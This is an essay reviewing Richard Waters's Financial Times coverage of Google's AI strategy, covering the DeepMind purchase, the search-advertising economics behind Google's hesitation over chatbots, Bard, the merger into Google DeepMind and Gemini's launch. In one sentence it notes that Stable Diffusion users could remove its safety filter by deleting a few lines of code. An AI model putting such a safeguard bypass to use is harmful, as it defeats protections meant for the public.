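# Richard Waters's Financial Times reporting on Google, DeepMind and Google's AI strategy

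## Google buys DeepMind and Waters interviews Larry Page, 2014 to 2022

Richard Waters is a journalist at the Financial Times (FT) who has written about Google since at least 2004, when the company went public. He has followed its work on artificial intelligence (AI) from San Francisco since 2014, when Google bought DeepMind, a London research company. His coverage extends through OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 to Google's current Gemini models. Google had the money, the data and many of the field's best researchers throughout, yet OpenAI, a much smaller company, released the product that brought AI to the general public. Waters wrote about this as it happened, so readers can now compare his judgments with what followed.

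Waters reported on finance before technology. According to the Computer History Museum's short biography, *Richard Waters*, he covered accountancy, tax and the capital markets for the FT in London, then spent nine years in New York as a Wall Street reporter, bureau chief and the paper's first information industries editor. He later became the FT's West Coast editor, and in 2004 he won a corporate finance reporter of the year award for his coverage of Google's flotation. He still held the West Coast post in 2018 and has since written as a columnist. In much of his writing on AI, he asks a financial reporter's questions, such as who will pay for a technology and whose business it might damage.

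Waters writes news reports, features and columns, and anyone who wants to hold him to a prediction needs to know which kind of article it appeared in. A news report sets out what happened and who says so, without the reporter's opinions. A feature (the FT calls its long ones Big Reads) gathers interviews around a theme. The writer picks the speakers and frames the question, but most of the judgments belong to the people he quotes, and a forecast may be theirs too. Waters argues in his own voice in his columns, so the forecasts there are his.

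The FT has commercial AI agreements with companies it covers, including a licensing deal signed with OpenAI in 2024. Tobitt (2026) reported in *Google promises ‘more focused deals’ with news publishers* that the FT's chief executive, Jon Slade, had announced another deal in February 2026 to license the paper's journalism to Google for a series of AI pilot projects.

### How search pays for research

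Google's AI research has always depended on money from the adverts beside its search results. Someone who types "car insurance" into Google is probably about to buy some, so insurers will pay to reach that person at that moment. Google auctions the space automatically. Each advertiser names the most it will pay for a click, and Google adjusts the bids for the quality of the adverts and how likely people are to click on them. The winner usually pays just enough to beat the advertiser ranked below. If three insurers with equally good adverts bid $5, $3 and $2, the highest bidder gets the top position and pays slightly more than $3, but only if the user clicks.

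Answering one more search costs Google very little, so a good part of that $3 is profit. Advertising brought in about nine-tenths of Google's revenue in 2014. A company with that income can employ hundreds of researchers for years without asking them for a product. It also has a lot to lose if people stop clicking on adverts, which was one reason Google later hesitated over chatbots.

By early 2014 Google already had a strong AI group of its own. Google Brain, a research division in California, worked on deep learning, a method that passes information through layers of artificial "neurons" and adjusts the connections between them until the right answer comes out. In 2012 its researchers reported a system that had learned to recognise cats in YouTube videos. Computers had been bad at this sort of recognition for decades. The same method soon improved speech recognition and translation, which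 Google could use immediately.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with a more distant goal, to build general-purpose algorithms that could learn many different tasks instead of being designed for one. Hassabis had been a teenage chess prodigy and a programmer of the game Theme Park before he took a doctorate in neuroscience, and the company hoped to borrow ideas from the brain. Google owned both DeepMind and Google Brain for nine years and ran them separately, then merged them in 2023 to form Google DeepMind, which describes them as two of the world's leading AI labs.

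### A company with no product

The Financial Times reported Google's purchase of DeepMind in January 2014, in *Google buys UK artificial intelligence start-up*. Two people familiar with the deal confirmed it, and one of them said that Google had moved very quickly to beat Facebook and was paying around £300m ($500m). The story circulates without a byline, and nothing ties it to Waters in particular.

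DeepMind was Google's largest European acquisition to that date, but it had been working in secret and had launched nothing. It had said that its first products would be in games, online shopping and simulations, though the Financial Times thought these were now unlikely to appear in their planned form. With little else available, the reporters relied on company records, job advertisements and a 2012 blog post by Larry Wasserman, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. One advertisement asked applicants whether they feared that London offered clever programmers nothing but "soul-crushing finance". Wasserman had met the company and understood that it was trying to build a system that thinks. He thought this sounded crazy until Legg told him which famous billionaires had invested. Peter Thiel's Founders Fund and Li Ka-shing's Horizons Ventures were among the backers.

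City AM's *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* gave a price a third higher than the FT's and dated DeepMind's founding to 2011, not 2012 as the FT had it. It also reported that DeepMind would stay in London and answer to Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer, under the executive Alan Eustace. Dean had helped start Google Brain, so this reporting line, which did not last, put DeepMind under a founder of Google's existing AI lab.

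Google was mostly buying DeepMind's team, along with its methods and the assurance that Facebook would not have either. Facebook had set up its own AI group late in 2013, and IBM was putting $1bn into a business around Watson, the system that had won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. DeepMind had nothing to sell, but it cost less than a sixth of the $3.2bn that Google had agreed to pay earlier the same month for Nest, a maker of smart home devices.

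The technology news site The Information reported that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee its use of DeepMind's technology, a detail missing from the FT's story. Sellers do not usually negotiate rules for how a buyer may use its purchase, and the condition suggests that DeepMind's founders took seriously the possibility that they might build something dangerous. The board's value as a safeguard is hard to assess because Google never published its membership. The agreement does show that the founders wanted some distance from Google from the start, years before they formally sought independence.

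### The Page interview

In October 2014, nine months after the purchase, Waters published a long interview with Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then its chief executive, about what Google meant to do with its money. Waters described a company using the proceeds of search advertising to "stake out positions in boom industries of the future", including biotechnology and robotics. Google planned to put hundreds of millions of dollars into Calico, its new company for research into the diseases of old age. Page told Waters that only about 50 investors in the world were chasing breakthroughs that could change most people's lives. He thought the main obstacle was a lack of people ambitious enough to try, rather than money or technical difficulty.

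Page discussed AI in terms of its effect on jobs, in a passage that Afflictor's *Richard Waters*, a blog's collection of extracts from Waters's articles, reprints at length. He argued that rapid progress in AI would make computers and robots good at most jobs. He said that nine in ten people would give up their current work if they had the chance, and that it made no sense to keep people working inefficiently just to preserve their jobs. He expected the falling cost of necessities to make up for lost wages in the short term. He also predicted that businesses would become ten times more efficient and that a comfortable life would become much cheaper. He saw no reason why the median house in Palo Alto, then more than $1m, should not cost $50,000.

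The argument depends on that last step about prices, which is weak. Cheap goods are of little help to someone with no income. A company that cuts its costs will cut its prices only if competitors force it to. The house in Palo Alto is also an odd example, since Page said that cheaper housing would depend more on policies to release land than on technology.

Waters saw at least part of the problem. He reported the claim about efficiency but added that the gains would have to lead to lower prices. He called Page a perennial optimist about technology. He wrote that the public had once greeted each of Google's schemes as a parent greets a child's finger paintings, but that rapid change was now making people afraid. When he raised the case of people who might regret losing their work, Page replied that there was no point in hankering after obsolete jobs. Waters did not challenge the reply. He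 expressed his doubts in asides and conditions, and did not set out the full case against Page in the exchange about work.

Arnold (2014), in *Google*, a post on a blog about search technology, thought Waters had been far too kind. He called the article part of a "massive public relations, marketing, brand boosting effort" and asked how many of the people put out of work by technology would agree with Page. This is partly unfair, because Waters had raised those same people with Page. But Arnold had a point about proportion, since the interview gives most of its space to Page's vision and a reader could easily forget the conditions.

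Waters had a better-founded question about whether one company could manage so many ventures. Page's answer was to run the new businesses as semi-independent units, and he admitted that one person can manage only so much. This part of the article best predicted what happened later. In 2015 Google created Alphabet, a holding company for Google and other businesses, and DeepMind became a separate company under it.

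DeepMind never comes up in the interview, which is strange in hindsight, since Page was forecasting machines that could do most jobs and had just bought a company that aimed to build a general learning machine. The most likely explanation is that in 2014 neither man saw AI research as the centre of Google's future. It was one of several expensive bets, and the cars and the biotechnology were easier to picture. They talked about search paying for the research, but neither suggested that the research might one day threaten search.

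### Waters on AI before ChatGPT

DeepMind became famous in the years that followed. In March 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one, and in 2020 its AlphaFold system predicted the shapes of proteins with an accuracy close to that of laboratory methods. There is little public record of what Waters thought of this. His articles available outside the FT's paywall, most of them from 2014 to 2018, cover the AI industry at large, and none is about DeepMind. They do show what he thought of the technology that both of Google's labs were using.

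In a 2014 article, Waters called deep learning systems "parlour tricks, albeit impressive ones", and said the important thing was to know where to use them and how far to trust them. He explained that the idea was decades old and that only the computing power of modern data centres had made it useful. He credited it with real results, including a Facebook system that identified faces with 97.35 per cent accuracy, and thought similar methods might one day interpret language and anticipate what people want.

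Waters's second doubt was whether anyone could make money from AI. As investors rushed into AI start-ups, he warned that many of the companies might struggle to find profitable uses for their technology. One founder he interviewed, Stephen Purpura of Context Relevant, did not think machine learning was a valuable business on its own and expected larger companies to buy many of the start-ups, as Google had already bought DeepMind. Waters also compared IBM's promises for Watson with the results, and found that a far-reaching partnership with Citibank had quickly come to nothing. None of his openly available articles examines DeepMind as closely, although it too had gone years without a commercial product.

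By 2018 Waters had grown more sceptical. *Why we are in danger of overestimating AI* (2018), his article on MHI Spectra, a website of the engineering group Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, opens with his judgment that AI was at risk of being overrated and that machines needed considerably more work to match human intelligence. He relied on others for the detailed case. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, complained that deep learning needed huge amounts of data and could not reason abstractly, and he feared another "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding like the one in the 1970s. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said that no deep learning program had the common sense of a small child. Andrew Ng, one of Google Brain's founders, said deep learning suited problems in which a clear input leads to a clear output.

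This was a fair description of the systems of 2018 but a poor guide to the next five years, for a reason the article itself contains. In one sentence near the end, Waters mentions two lines of research that might get past the limits: unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data, and transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned from one set of data to a different problem. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, combine the two. They learn to predict the next word across a vast amount of ordinary text, then apply what they have learned to other tasks without being trained for each one.

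Later that year, Waters (2018) returned to the subject of Page's forecast in *Artificial intelligence*, a Big Read, without mentioning Page. He wrote that humans were not obsolete yet, and that most experts expected people to go on working alongside intelligent machines. He quoted eight people on how badly this could go. His main example was a self-driving Uber test car that had killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its back-up driver was distracted. Stefan Heck, whose company makes technology to keep professional drivers alert, cited Stanford research showing that a driver needs at least six seconds to regain awareness and take back control. Illah Nourbakhsh, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, doubted that doctors would feel free to overrule a diagnostic system, even if its makers said humans had the last word. The article is typical of Waters's features in that it covers practical failures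 carefully, treats critics generously, and makes few predictions that could later be proved wrong.

He also covered the larger fear that AI might escape human control. In February 2017 he interviewed Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, for FT Tech Tonic's *When machines outsmart their human designers* (2017), a podcast episode about the risks of AI and how to develop machines that avoid them. Russell also warns in the Big Read that a government could easily remove the human operator from an armed drone in a national emergency.

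The early article that bears most directly on Google's later troubles is about voice assistants on mobile phones. Waters took Microsoft's Cortana as his example. It could find a flight in a user's email and work out when to leave for the airport, but Microsoft made it ask permission first. He expected such restraint to disappear as the big technology companies raced to build assistants that chose on their users' behalf, and he thought these assistants would have the power to decide whether many other businesses succeeded or failed. He wrote that a handful of them might come to dominate, much as Google's search engine had drawn in so many of the world's queries. He did not ask what would happen to Google's search business if another company built the assistant.

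## ChatGPT, Bard and Google's reasons for holding back, early 2023

ChatGPT was released free on 30 November 2022 and had 100 million users within two months. In late January 2023 Microsoft finalised a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. Days later, in *How will Google solve its AI conundrum?*, Waters and Murgia (2023) asked why Google had let OpenAI release a chatbot to the public first. The feature, written with Madhumita Murgia, who also covers AI for the FT, draws heavily on interviews with former Google employees, several of them anonymous. The Irish Times reprinted it on 2 February.

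Google already had the technology. Kahn (2023) recounts in *Inside Google's scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business* that Google's researchers devised the transformer, the neural network design behind ChatGPT and its rivals, in 2017, and had a fluent chatbot of their own, LaMDA, by 2021. Waters and Murgia also pointed to PaLM, a Google language model with three times as many parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) as the one behind ChatGPT. Larger models are not always better, but PaLM showed that Google could work on OpenAI's scale. Waters and Murgia reported that Google's engineers had been trying for months to turn LaMDA into a consumer product. Google said only that it planned to announce "more experiences externally soon".

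### What a chatbot would do to search profits

Waters and Murgia give their own explanation in the opening lines, which is that politicians and regulators were watching Google and it had a very profitable business to defend. For the second point they relied on Sridhar Ramaswamy, who had once run Google's advertising. He told them that direct answers would lead to fewer searches. People who get a good answer at once don't need to rephrase the question and search again, so Google has fewer searches to sell adverts against. Ramaswamy called this "a classic innovator's dilemma" and said that if he were running a $150bn business, "I'd be terrified of this thing".

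Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, used the phrase "innovator's dilemma" to describe how well-run companies can lose their markets. A new technology appears that earns less than the old one and at first works less well. The company's best customers don't want it, so the managers sensibly keep investing in the existing product, until a newcomer improves the new technology enough to take the market. Google fits part of this description. Its existing product earned a fortune, while its new one often got facts wrong and had no obvious place for adverts. But Christensen's managers neglect the new technology, whereas Google had invented much of it and paid for years of research. The newcomers' products in his account also tend to be cheaper, but a chatbot's answer cost more to produce than a page of links.

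Ramaswamy estimated from OpenAI's prices that having a language model read every page in a search index and use the results to generate direct answers would cost $120m. A business with $150bn in annual revenue takes in that much in about seven hours, so this expense cannot have held Google back. The cost of each answer matters more, because Google would pay it with every search. Analysts at Morgan Stanley estimated it at about seven times the cost of an ordinary search.

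The effect on profits is easier to see per search. Morgan Stanley also estimated that Google handled 3.3 trillion queries a year, according to a Reuters report carried by VOA. Revenue of $150bn works out at about 4.5 cents a search. The table assumes that an ordinary search cost 0.2 cents to answer, and that people who get a written answer click on 30 per cent fewer adverts. Its margins don't subtract staff pay or what Google pays phone and browser companies to make it their default search engine.

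| | Revenue per search | Cost of the answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 4.5 cents | 0.2 cents (assumed) | 4.3 cents |
| AI answer, same clicks | 4.5 cents | 1.4 cents | 3.1 cents |
| AI answer, 30 per cent fewer clicks (assumed) | 3.2 cents | 1.4 cents | 1.8 cents |

The higher cost alone cuts the margin by more than a quarter, and the lost clicks bring the cut to nearly three-fifths. If every search produced an AI answer, the extra computing would cost about $40bn a year. If one search in ten did, it would cost about $4bn, in line with the several billion dollars that analysts predicted to Reuters. Alphabet's net income in 2022 was nearly $60bn.

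These averages cover searches that differ widely in value. A question about the height of Everest earns Google little or nothing, so a written answer adds a small cost and loses hardly any clicks. A search for car insurance may bring in several dollars, so a lost click matters far more than the extra 1.2 cents. Google could therefore limit its losses by choosing which searches got an AI answer, an option that Waters and Murgia did not discuss.

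Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a standard search, but he expected fine-tuning to bring this down quickly. Alphabet's total spending on AI has still grown. Its capital spending was around $90bn in 2025, with about $180bn planned for 2026, although part of that serves its cloud customers. The fall in searches that Ramaswamy anticipated has not yet happened. The number of Google searches grew by more than 20 per cent in 2024, according to data in Fortune's *An Apple exec suggested AI chatbots were eroding Google’s search business*.

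Ramaswamy had a stake in the argument because he had co-founded Neeva, a search engine that sold subscriptions and had just added a chatbot. The Economist's *Is Google’s 20-year dominance of search in peril?* reported that he hoped the chatbot would help Neeva grow from almost 2m users to between 5m and 10m subscribers. His warning that adverts would trap Google was close to a sales pitch for Neeva, which closed its search engine in May 2023.

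Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was happy to see search become less profitable. When he unveiled an AI version of Bing on 7 February, he predicted that gross margins in search would "drop forever", according to an FT report that The Irish Times reprinted as *Microsoft targets Google's search dominance with AI-powered Bing* (2023). The Week's *Search wars* credits the report to Waters and Murgia. Bing had about 3 per cent of searches worldwide, so any profit it won from Google was a gain. Google had 93 per cent and, Nadella said, had to "defend it all".

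### Harm, reputation and complacency

Waters and Murgia's feature opens with regulators and profits as reasons Google held back. Halfway through, Waters and Murgia report a different account from current and former employees who had worked close to Google's AI research. These employees said the biggest constraints had been concern about harm, the effect of any harm on Google's reputation, and a failure to take the competition seriously. The feature does not try to reconcile the two accounts.

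A former Google scientist who had gone on to run an AI company said, "I think they were asleep at the wheel." This person thought everyone had underestimated how much language models would disrupt search. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the innovator's dilemma, because managers who don't see a threat to search can't be holding back a product to protect it. Each explanation could still be true of different people at the company.

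James Manyika gave Waters and Murgia Google's official case for caution, saying that generative AI was inherently prone to wrong answers and could produce misinformation, so Google was "not rushing to put these things out". *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating* (Robison, 2022) reports that Manyika, a former McKinsey executive, had become Google's first senior vice-president for technology and society in January 2022. A former Google executive told Waters and Murgia that by then the company's leaders had begun to worry that sudden advances in AI would alarm the public about how much power one company held.

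He said this only days before ChatGPT's release, when he did not yet have to explain why Google had fallen behind, so it is more credible than Google's later explanations. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice-president of research at Google, had made a similar case about four weeks before the release. He said it would not be responsible for Google to lead the way in letting people mass-produce material without controls (O'Brien, 2023, *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*).

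Ramaswamy thought the public would forgive a start-up more readily than Google. Hate speech near Google's name would be a real problem, he said, while a start-up could argue that it was only summarising the internet. Waters and Murgia supported this with two cases. In 2021 the makers of the online game AI Dungeon licensed OpenAI's GPT model, and within a few months players were using it to write scenes of child sexual abuse. OpenAI eventually pressed the company to moderate the game better. Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could remove its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. A former Google researcher said the backlash would have been far worse at Google. This is plausible, but the two cases show only that smaller companies survived such failures.

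Two prominent AI researchers had already left Google after a public dispute, which began in 2020, over a paper on the risks of language models. One was Timnit Gebru, technical co-lead of Google's ethical AI team. Robison writes that Google fired her, while Google maintained that she had resigned. Waters and Murgia treat the dispute as a reason Google faced extra scrutiny. It also counts against Manyika's account, because a company worried mainly about harm from its language models had good reason to keep the people studying that harm.

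### Caution and commercial interest

Google would have kept LaMDA private before ChatGPT's release whether it was cautious or greedy, so that decision doesn't show which it was. Concern for its reputation fits both explanations, since a company with a damaged reputation loses users and advertisers. Google's handling of products that did not compete with search is better evidence of its motives.

Wordcraft, a writing assistant derived from LaMDA, posed little threat to search adverts, yet Google limited it to invited authors. One of them, the novelist Robin Sloan, told O'Brien he believed Google was being thoughtful and cautious. Google had also developed image generators without opening them to everyone, and Ghahramani admitted that the excitement over OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, was "a little bit annoying". A weak incentive might explain these cases better than fear of losing search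 revenue, because neither product promised much income and even a small risk could seem not worth taking. Sloan also found Wordcraft of little use, which suggests another reason for not releasing it more widely.

The speed of Google's response to ChatGPT is the best evidence against caution as its reason for holding back. If Google was waiting because chatbots made errors and could be abused, ChatGPT's success had not solved either problem. Yet the New York Times reported in January 2023 that Google would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take, according to ITPro's *Google’s latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered*. Google announced its own chatbot within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release.

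The US Department of Justice used this point in its antitrust case against Google in the autumn of 2023. *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* (Alba and Nylen, 2023) describes the department's theory that Google had held back generative AI for fear of losing its search monopoly. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran search, testified that Google had thought it "not quite yet responsible" to release the technology, because of concerns about factuality and toxicity. Both sides had an interest in their version. The government had to show harm to consumers, and deliberately delaying a useful product would count as harm, while Google needed an innocent reason for the delay.

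Google can fairly say that another chatbot added less risk once millions of people were using ChatGPT and had begun to expect mistakes. Jack Krawczyk, who led product work on Bard, told Kahn that Google had been waiting for a signal that people were ready. But this mostly explains why Google did not want to go first and take the blame. Google most likely feared embarrassment and saw too little money in a chatbot to risk it, until ChatGPT made waiting more dangerous than acting. Neither the feature nor Alba and Nylen's account of the trial cites a document or witness showing that an executive shelved a finished chatbot to protect adverts.

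### Bard and the investment in Anthropic

In early February, Waters and Kadhim Shubber reported that Google had also invested about $300m in another chatbot developer, Anthropic, a start-up founded in 2021 (TipRanks, *Google invests $300M in AI startup Anthropic, FT reports*). Google would get a stake of about 10 per cent, which valued Anthropic at roughly $3bn, and Anthropic had to spend the money on Google's cloud computing. According to further passages quoted in *Google invests USD300mn in artificial intelligence start-up*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Google's cloud division had made the investment in late 2022, and Anthropic had not yet released its chatbot, Claude, to the public.

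The arrangement suited a company worried about its reputation, since Google could profit from a chatbot without taking the blame for it. Waters and Shubber's sources gave a narrower account, saying that Google was acting only as a technology supplier, unlike Microsoft, which was building OpenAI's work into its own products.

Waters and Murgia had reported that a former researcher doubted anyone at Google was ready to take responsibility for releasing AI faster. On 6 February, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, announced Bard. Bove (2023), in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*, reported that Bard ran on LaMDA and that Google offered it first to "trusted testers". A screenshot in the announcement showed Bard crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but astronomers had taken one with a telescope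 on Earth in 2004.

Alphabet's shares fell 7.7 per cent after journalists reported the mistake, cutting the company's value by about $100bn. The error was probably not the only cause. Microsoft had shown its new Bing the day before, and Google held its own event in Paris on the day of the fall, so investors had other reasons to reconsider search. Still, Manyika had warned about this kind of error, and Google had chosen the example itself.

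The work behind Bard was hurried too. Kahn cites a contractor who told the Washington Post that raters had as little as five minutes to check detailed answers on subjects such as the origins of the American Civil War. Some contractors feared the pressure would make Bard unsafe. Google replied that their ratings were only one of many data points it used to train and test the system.

Google opened Bard to the public in the US and the UK on 21 March (The Irish Times, *Google opens access to Bard chatbot*, 2023), shortly after OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4. In June, two months after Google merged its two AI labs, Bard's website had 142.6m visits and ChatGPT's had 1.8bn. Microsoft had not gained much from moving early either. Bing's share of searches was still about 2.8 per cent that summer, and Google's had risen slightly.

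### Later accounts from inside Google

Former employees who spoke to Kahn in 2023 blamed complacency and bureaucracy. Praveen Seshadri, who had joined Google when it bought his start-up, wrote that the company lacked urgency and that its "money-printing machine called 'Ads'" hid its other faults. Ramaswamy had described search profits as making Google afraid to act, but in Seshadri's account they made it complacent.

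Pichai gave his own explanation in October 2025. In NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*, he credits OpenAI with going first and says Google's chatbot still had too many problems for people to have accepted it from Google. He thought Google would probably have launched it a few months later anyway. Nobody can check that claim, but the rest of his account agrees with what Manyika said before ChatGPT appeared and with Ramaswamy's point that people held Google to a higher standard.

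Google co-founder Sergey Brin was blunter in a talk at Stanford that December. Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* reports him saying that Google had "for sure messed up" and had been "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots say dumb things. This supports what employees told Waters and Murgia, that reputation was one of the main constraints. Brin also said that Google had not taken the transformer seriously enough after 2017 and had not invested in the computing power to scale it up. Waters and Murgia missed this, having asked why Google would not release what it had built and largely assumed that its technology was strong.

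Neither Pichai nor Brin blamed the advertising business in these remarks. That is weak evidence that advertising played no part, because admitting that Google had delayed a product to protect search would have supported the government's argument in court.

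## The merger into Google DeepMind and the launch of Gemini, 2023

In April 2023, while Bard was still struggling to attract users, Google merged its two AI labs, which ended DeepMind's push for independence. DeepMind's founders had negotiated a good deal of autonomy when they sold the company in 2014, and had then spent years trying to get more.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

Much of the detail about the talks comes from Parmy Olson, who broke the story in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021, and Sebastian Mallaby, who later wrote a biography of Demis Hassabis. One proposal was for a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. Neither company could have outvoted the other without the votes of some independents, so Alphabet might have paid for a lab it could not direct.

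*What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), a summary of the Journal's story, says DeepMind's leaders also proposed a partial spin-out and a legal structure that non-profit groups use. The founders reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were working on. Google replied that this made no sense after all the money it had put into DeepMind, according to a news report quoted in the forum post *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging*.

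Google had the stronger position because DeepMind sold almost nothing outside Alphabet and needed more and more computing power. Alphabet called off the talks in April 2021. Singh adds that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. The founders had instead wanted outsiders to hold the balance of power.

Hassabis may also have wanted control for its own sake. Reuters (2025) interviewed more than 30 current and former DeepMind employees and investors, along with dozens of other people, and concluded that his desire for control had at times worked against Google's profits. That desire is hard to separate from his concern about safety, because an independent board would have served both.

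None of Waters's openly available articles deals with the talks. They were a test of Page's plan for semi-independent units.

### Two labs become one

Google had reasons to merge the labs even without ChatGPT. Kahn explained in Fortune (2023), a week after the announcement, that the labs had begun with different specialities. DeepMind worked on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, while Google Brain focused on images and language. Brain's researchers largely chose their own projects. At DeepMind, Hassabis set his teams grand challenges, moved staff to whichever team was making progress and closed projects that missed their targets.

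The labs competed for staff and for time in Google's data centres. At a conference in 2018, Kahn watched two DeepMind researchers ask a pair from Brain why they had not tried an obvious extension of their method. One answered that they would have if DeepMind had not been "hogging" the computing power. By 2023 the labs were also duplicating each other's work. DeepMind's language model Gopher and chatbot Sparrow were counterparts to Brain's PaLM and LaMDA. Google was paying twice for very expensive research while still trailing OpenAI.

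Sundar Pichai announced the merger on 20 April. In a note to staff, which Google published, he said that putting the researchers in one team with Google's computing resources would "significantly accelerate" the company's progress. Hassabis became chief executive of Google DeepMind. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) later reported his move from that post to chairman. Jeff Dean became Google's chief scientist, reporting to Pichai, and was to help lead the most important technical projects. The first of these, which became Gemini, was a series of "powerful, multimodal AI models", meaning models that handle images, sound or video as well as text.

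Hassabis gave staff much the same reasons in the note published by Google DeepMind (2023), writing that the work needed greater speed and simpler decision-making. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a DeepMind researcher, would lead a new scientific board to oversee research. Eli Collins joined Hassabis's leadership team as head of product, which gave the lab a clearer link to Google's products.

DeepMind lost its separate status, but Hassabis, its chief executive, took charge of Google's main AI research. Dean's old lab now reported to him, which reversed the reporting line of 2014.

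Waters wrote the FT's news story on the merger, *Alphabet merges DeepMind and Google Brain AI research units*, and Murgia wrote the paper's longer analysis, *Google's DeepMind-Brain merger*.

Kahn thought the merger made sense for Alphabet but might be bad for everyone else. DeepMind had given away AlphaFold's predictions for almost every known protein, and he feared that Google would now have less patience for science with no bearing on its business. He also worried that the lab would move too fast. Hassabis had argued against "moving fast and breaking things", but his researchers were now under more commercial pressure than ever.

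The fear about science has proved partly right. Google DeepMind kept working on proteins and published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, but at first it withheld the code and let outside scientists use the program only through a website that limited what they could do. After researchers complained, it released the code that November for non-commercial use.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging* asked whether the merger would neuter or isolate DeepMind's safety team. Both notes to staff promised safe and responsible development, but neither mentioned that team. Pichai left Google's separate responsible AI work in Google Research, under James Manyika, so those researchers were outside the unit building the models.

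### Waters on Gemini

Google launched Gemini on 6 December 2023. Waters assessed it that week in a Financial Times column, *Google pins its hopes on Gemini to leapfrog GPT-4*. He wrote that after a year, Google had finally delivered a "coherent response" to ChatGPT. He does not explain what had been incoherent before, but he probably meant that Bard was a single product released in a hurry, while Gemini was a family of models that Google could put into phones, its browser, its chatbot and the services it sold to businesses.

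Gemini came in three sizes, since a larger model usually gives better answers but costs more to run. Waters compared each with a rival. Nano was small enough for a phone and competed with the smallest version of Llama 2, which Meta let others download. Pro was aimed at GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. Ultra, Google's main hope, was meant to match or beat GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model, but was not due for release until early 2024.

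The version of Gemini that people could try was a disappointment. Bard now ran on Gemini Pro, which Lee (2023), in *Google Gemini and the future of large language models*, found roughly comparable to GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT of a year earlier. Lee called Gemini's performance mediocre and complained that only four paragraphs of Google's 62-page paper explained how the models were built. Every's *Will Google's Bard Be a Destination Chatbot?* (2023) reported that even finding Gemini was difficult and described searching Google's announcement for a link to try it.

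For Ultra there were only Google's own figures. Google said that it beat the best existing results on 30 of 32 widely used academic tests, as Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini* reported. The most prominent was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Google advertised a score of 90.0 per cent for Ultra against 86.4 per cent for GPT-4, but it had tested the two models differently. GPT-4 had seen five sample questions with their answers and then replied once. Ultra had worked through each question 32 times and usually gave its most common answer. Google's technical paper also contains the fairer comparisons:

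| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five sample questions, one reply | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 attempts at each question | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Gemini Ultra led under one testing method and trailed under the other. Waters did not discuss the tests, but he rightly cautioned that it was too soon to tell whether Google had achieved the technical superiority it claimed.

Waters was more confident about Google's commercial advantages. Google had said it would add Gemini to Chrome, which had more than 60 per cent of the browser market. Waters thought this would give billions of people instant access to tools that could, for example, analyse a web page. He added that competition regulators would be watching closely as Google used its market power this way.

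Waters also saw an opening for Google in OpenAI's troubles. OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November and taken him back within days. Waters expected the many businesses that had built their AI plans on OpenAI's models to look for a second supplier. That was a reasonable forecast, but those businesses could also choose Anthropic, which Google partly owned.

Waters mostly reported Google's own claims about what Gemini could do, and attributed them to the company. Google said it had designed Gemini to be multimodal from the outset, and that this made it better than GPT-4 at everyday tasks that depend on sight and hearing. Waters thought this might be a step towards AI that works better in the physical world, but he did not know what uses it would have. Google also claimed that Gemini could reason and plan. Waters himself argued that an assistant that can plan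 could break a complicated problem into steps, and that if it could also use other internet services, it could become an agent and carry out those steps itself. His example was a shopping agent that finds a product and pays for it.

In 2014 Waters had worried about the power such assistants would have over other businesses, but in 2023 he was more interested in who would build them first. He called this race one of the key AI battles of "2024 and beyond", just after OpenAI announced that its users could make rudimentary agents and offer them for sale. His date was a little early, since Google and its main rivals did not show agents that could operate a web browser until late 2024, and most of those were experimental.

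### Thompson on the same launch

Later that month, Ben Thompson gave a fuller account of Google's position in *Google’s True Moonshot*, published in his technology newsletter, Stratechery. He began his discussion of Gemini with a promotional video that Waters had not mentioned. It appeared to show a person talking with Gemini while it watched what they were doing. Olson, by then a columnist at Bloomberg, reported that Google had in fact given the model still images and typed prompts. Thompson called the video a bizarre mistake but believed Google was better placed than any other company to build what it showed.

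He also gave reasons other than distribution. Google designed its own AI chips, so it depended less on Nvidia and could answer questions more cheaply. It owned YouTube and its enormous store of recorded speech. It also sold phones and could build voice conversation into them, while ChatGPT users had to open an app, switch on voice mode and wait for a connection.

Thompson also had better evidence for the value of distribution. A Google executive had testified in the search antitrust trial that, two years after Apple replaced Google Maps as the iPhone's default map, Google had regained only 40 per cent of its mobile map traffic. Many people evidently use whatever app comes with their device, even if they used to prefer another. This supports Waters's point about Chrome and explains why regulators would care.

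Thompson and Waters differed most over money. Thompson asked where the adverts would go if an assistant simply gave people the right answer, a question he had been asking since 2016. Waters left it out of his column, although the threat to search profits had been central to his feature with Murgia in January. He treated agents as a prize for Google, but his own example, a shopping agent, leaves its user with no adverts to click on.

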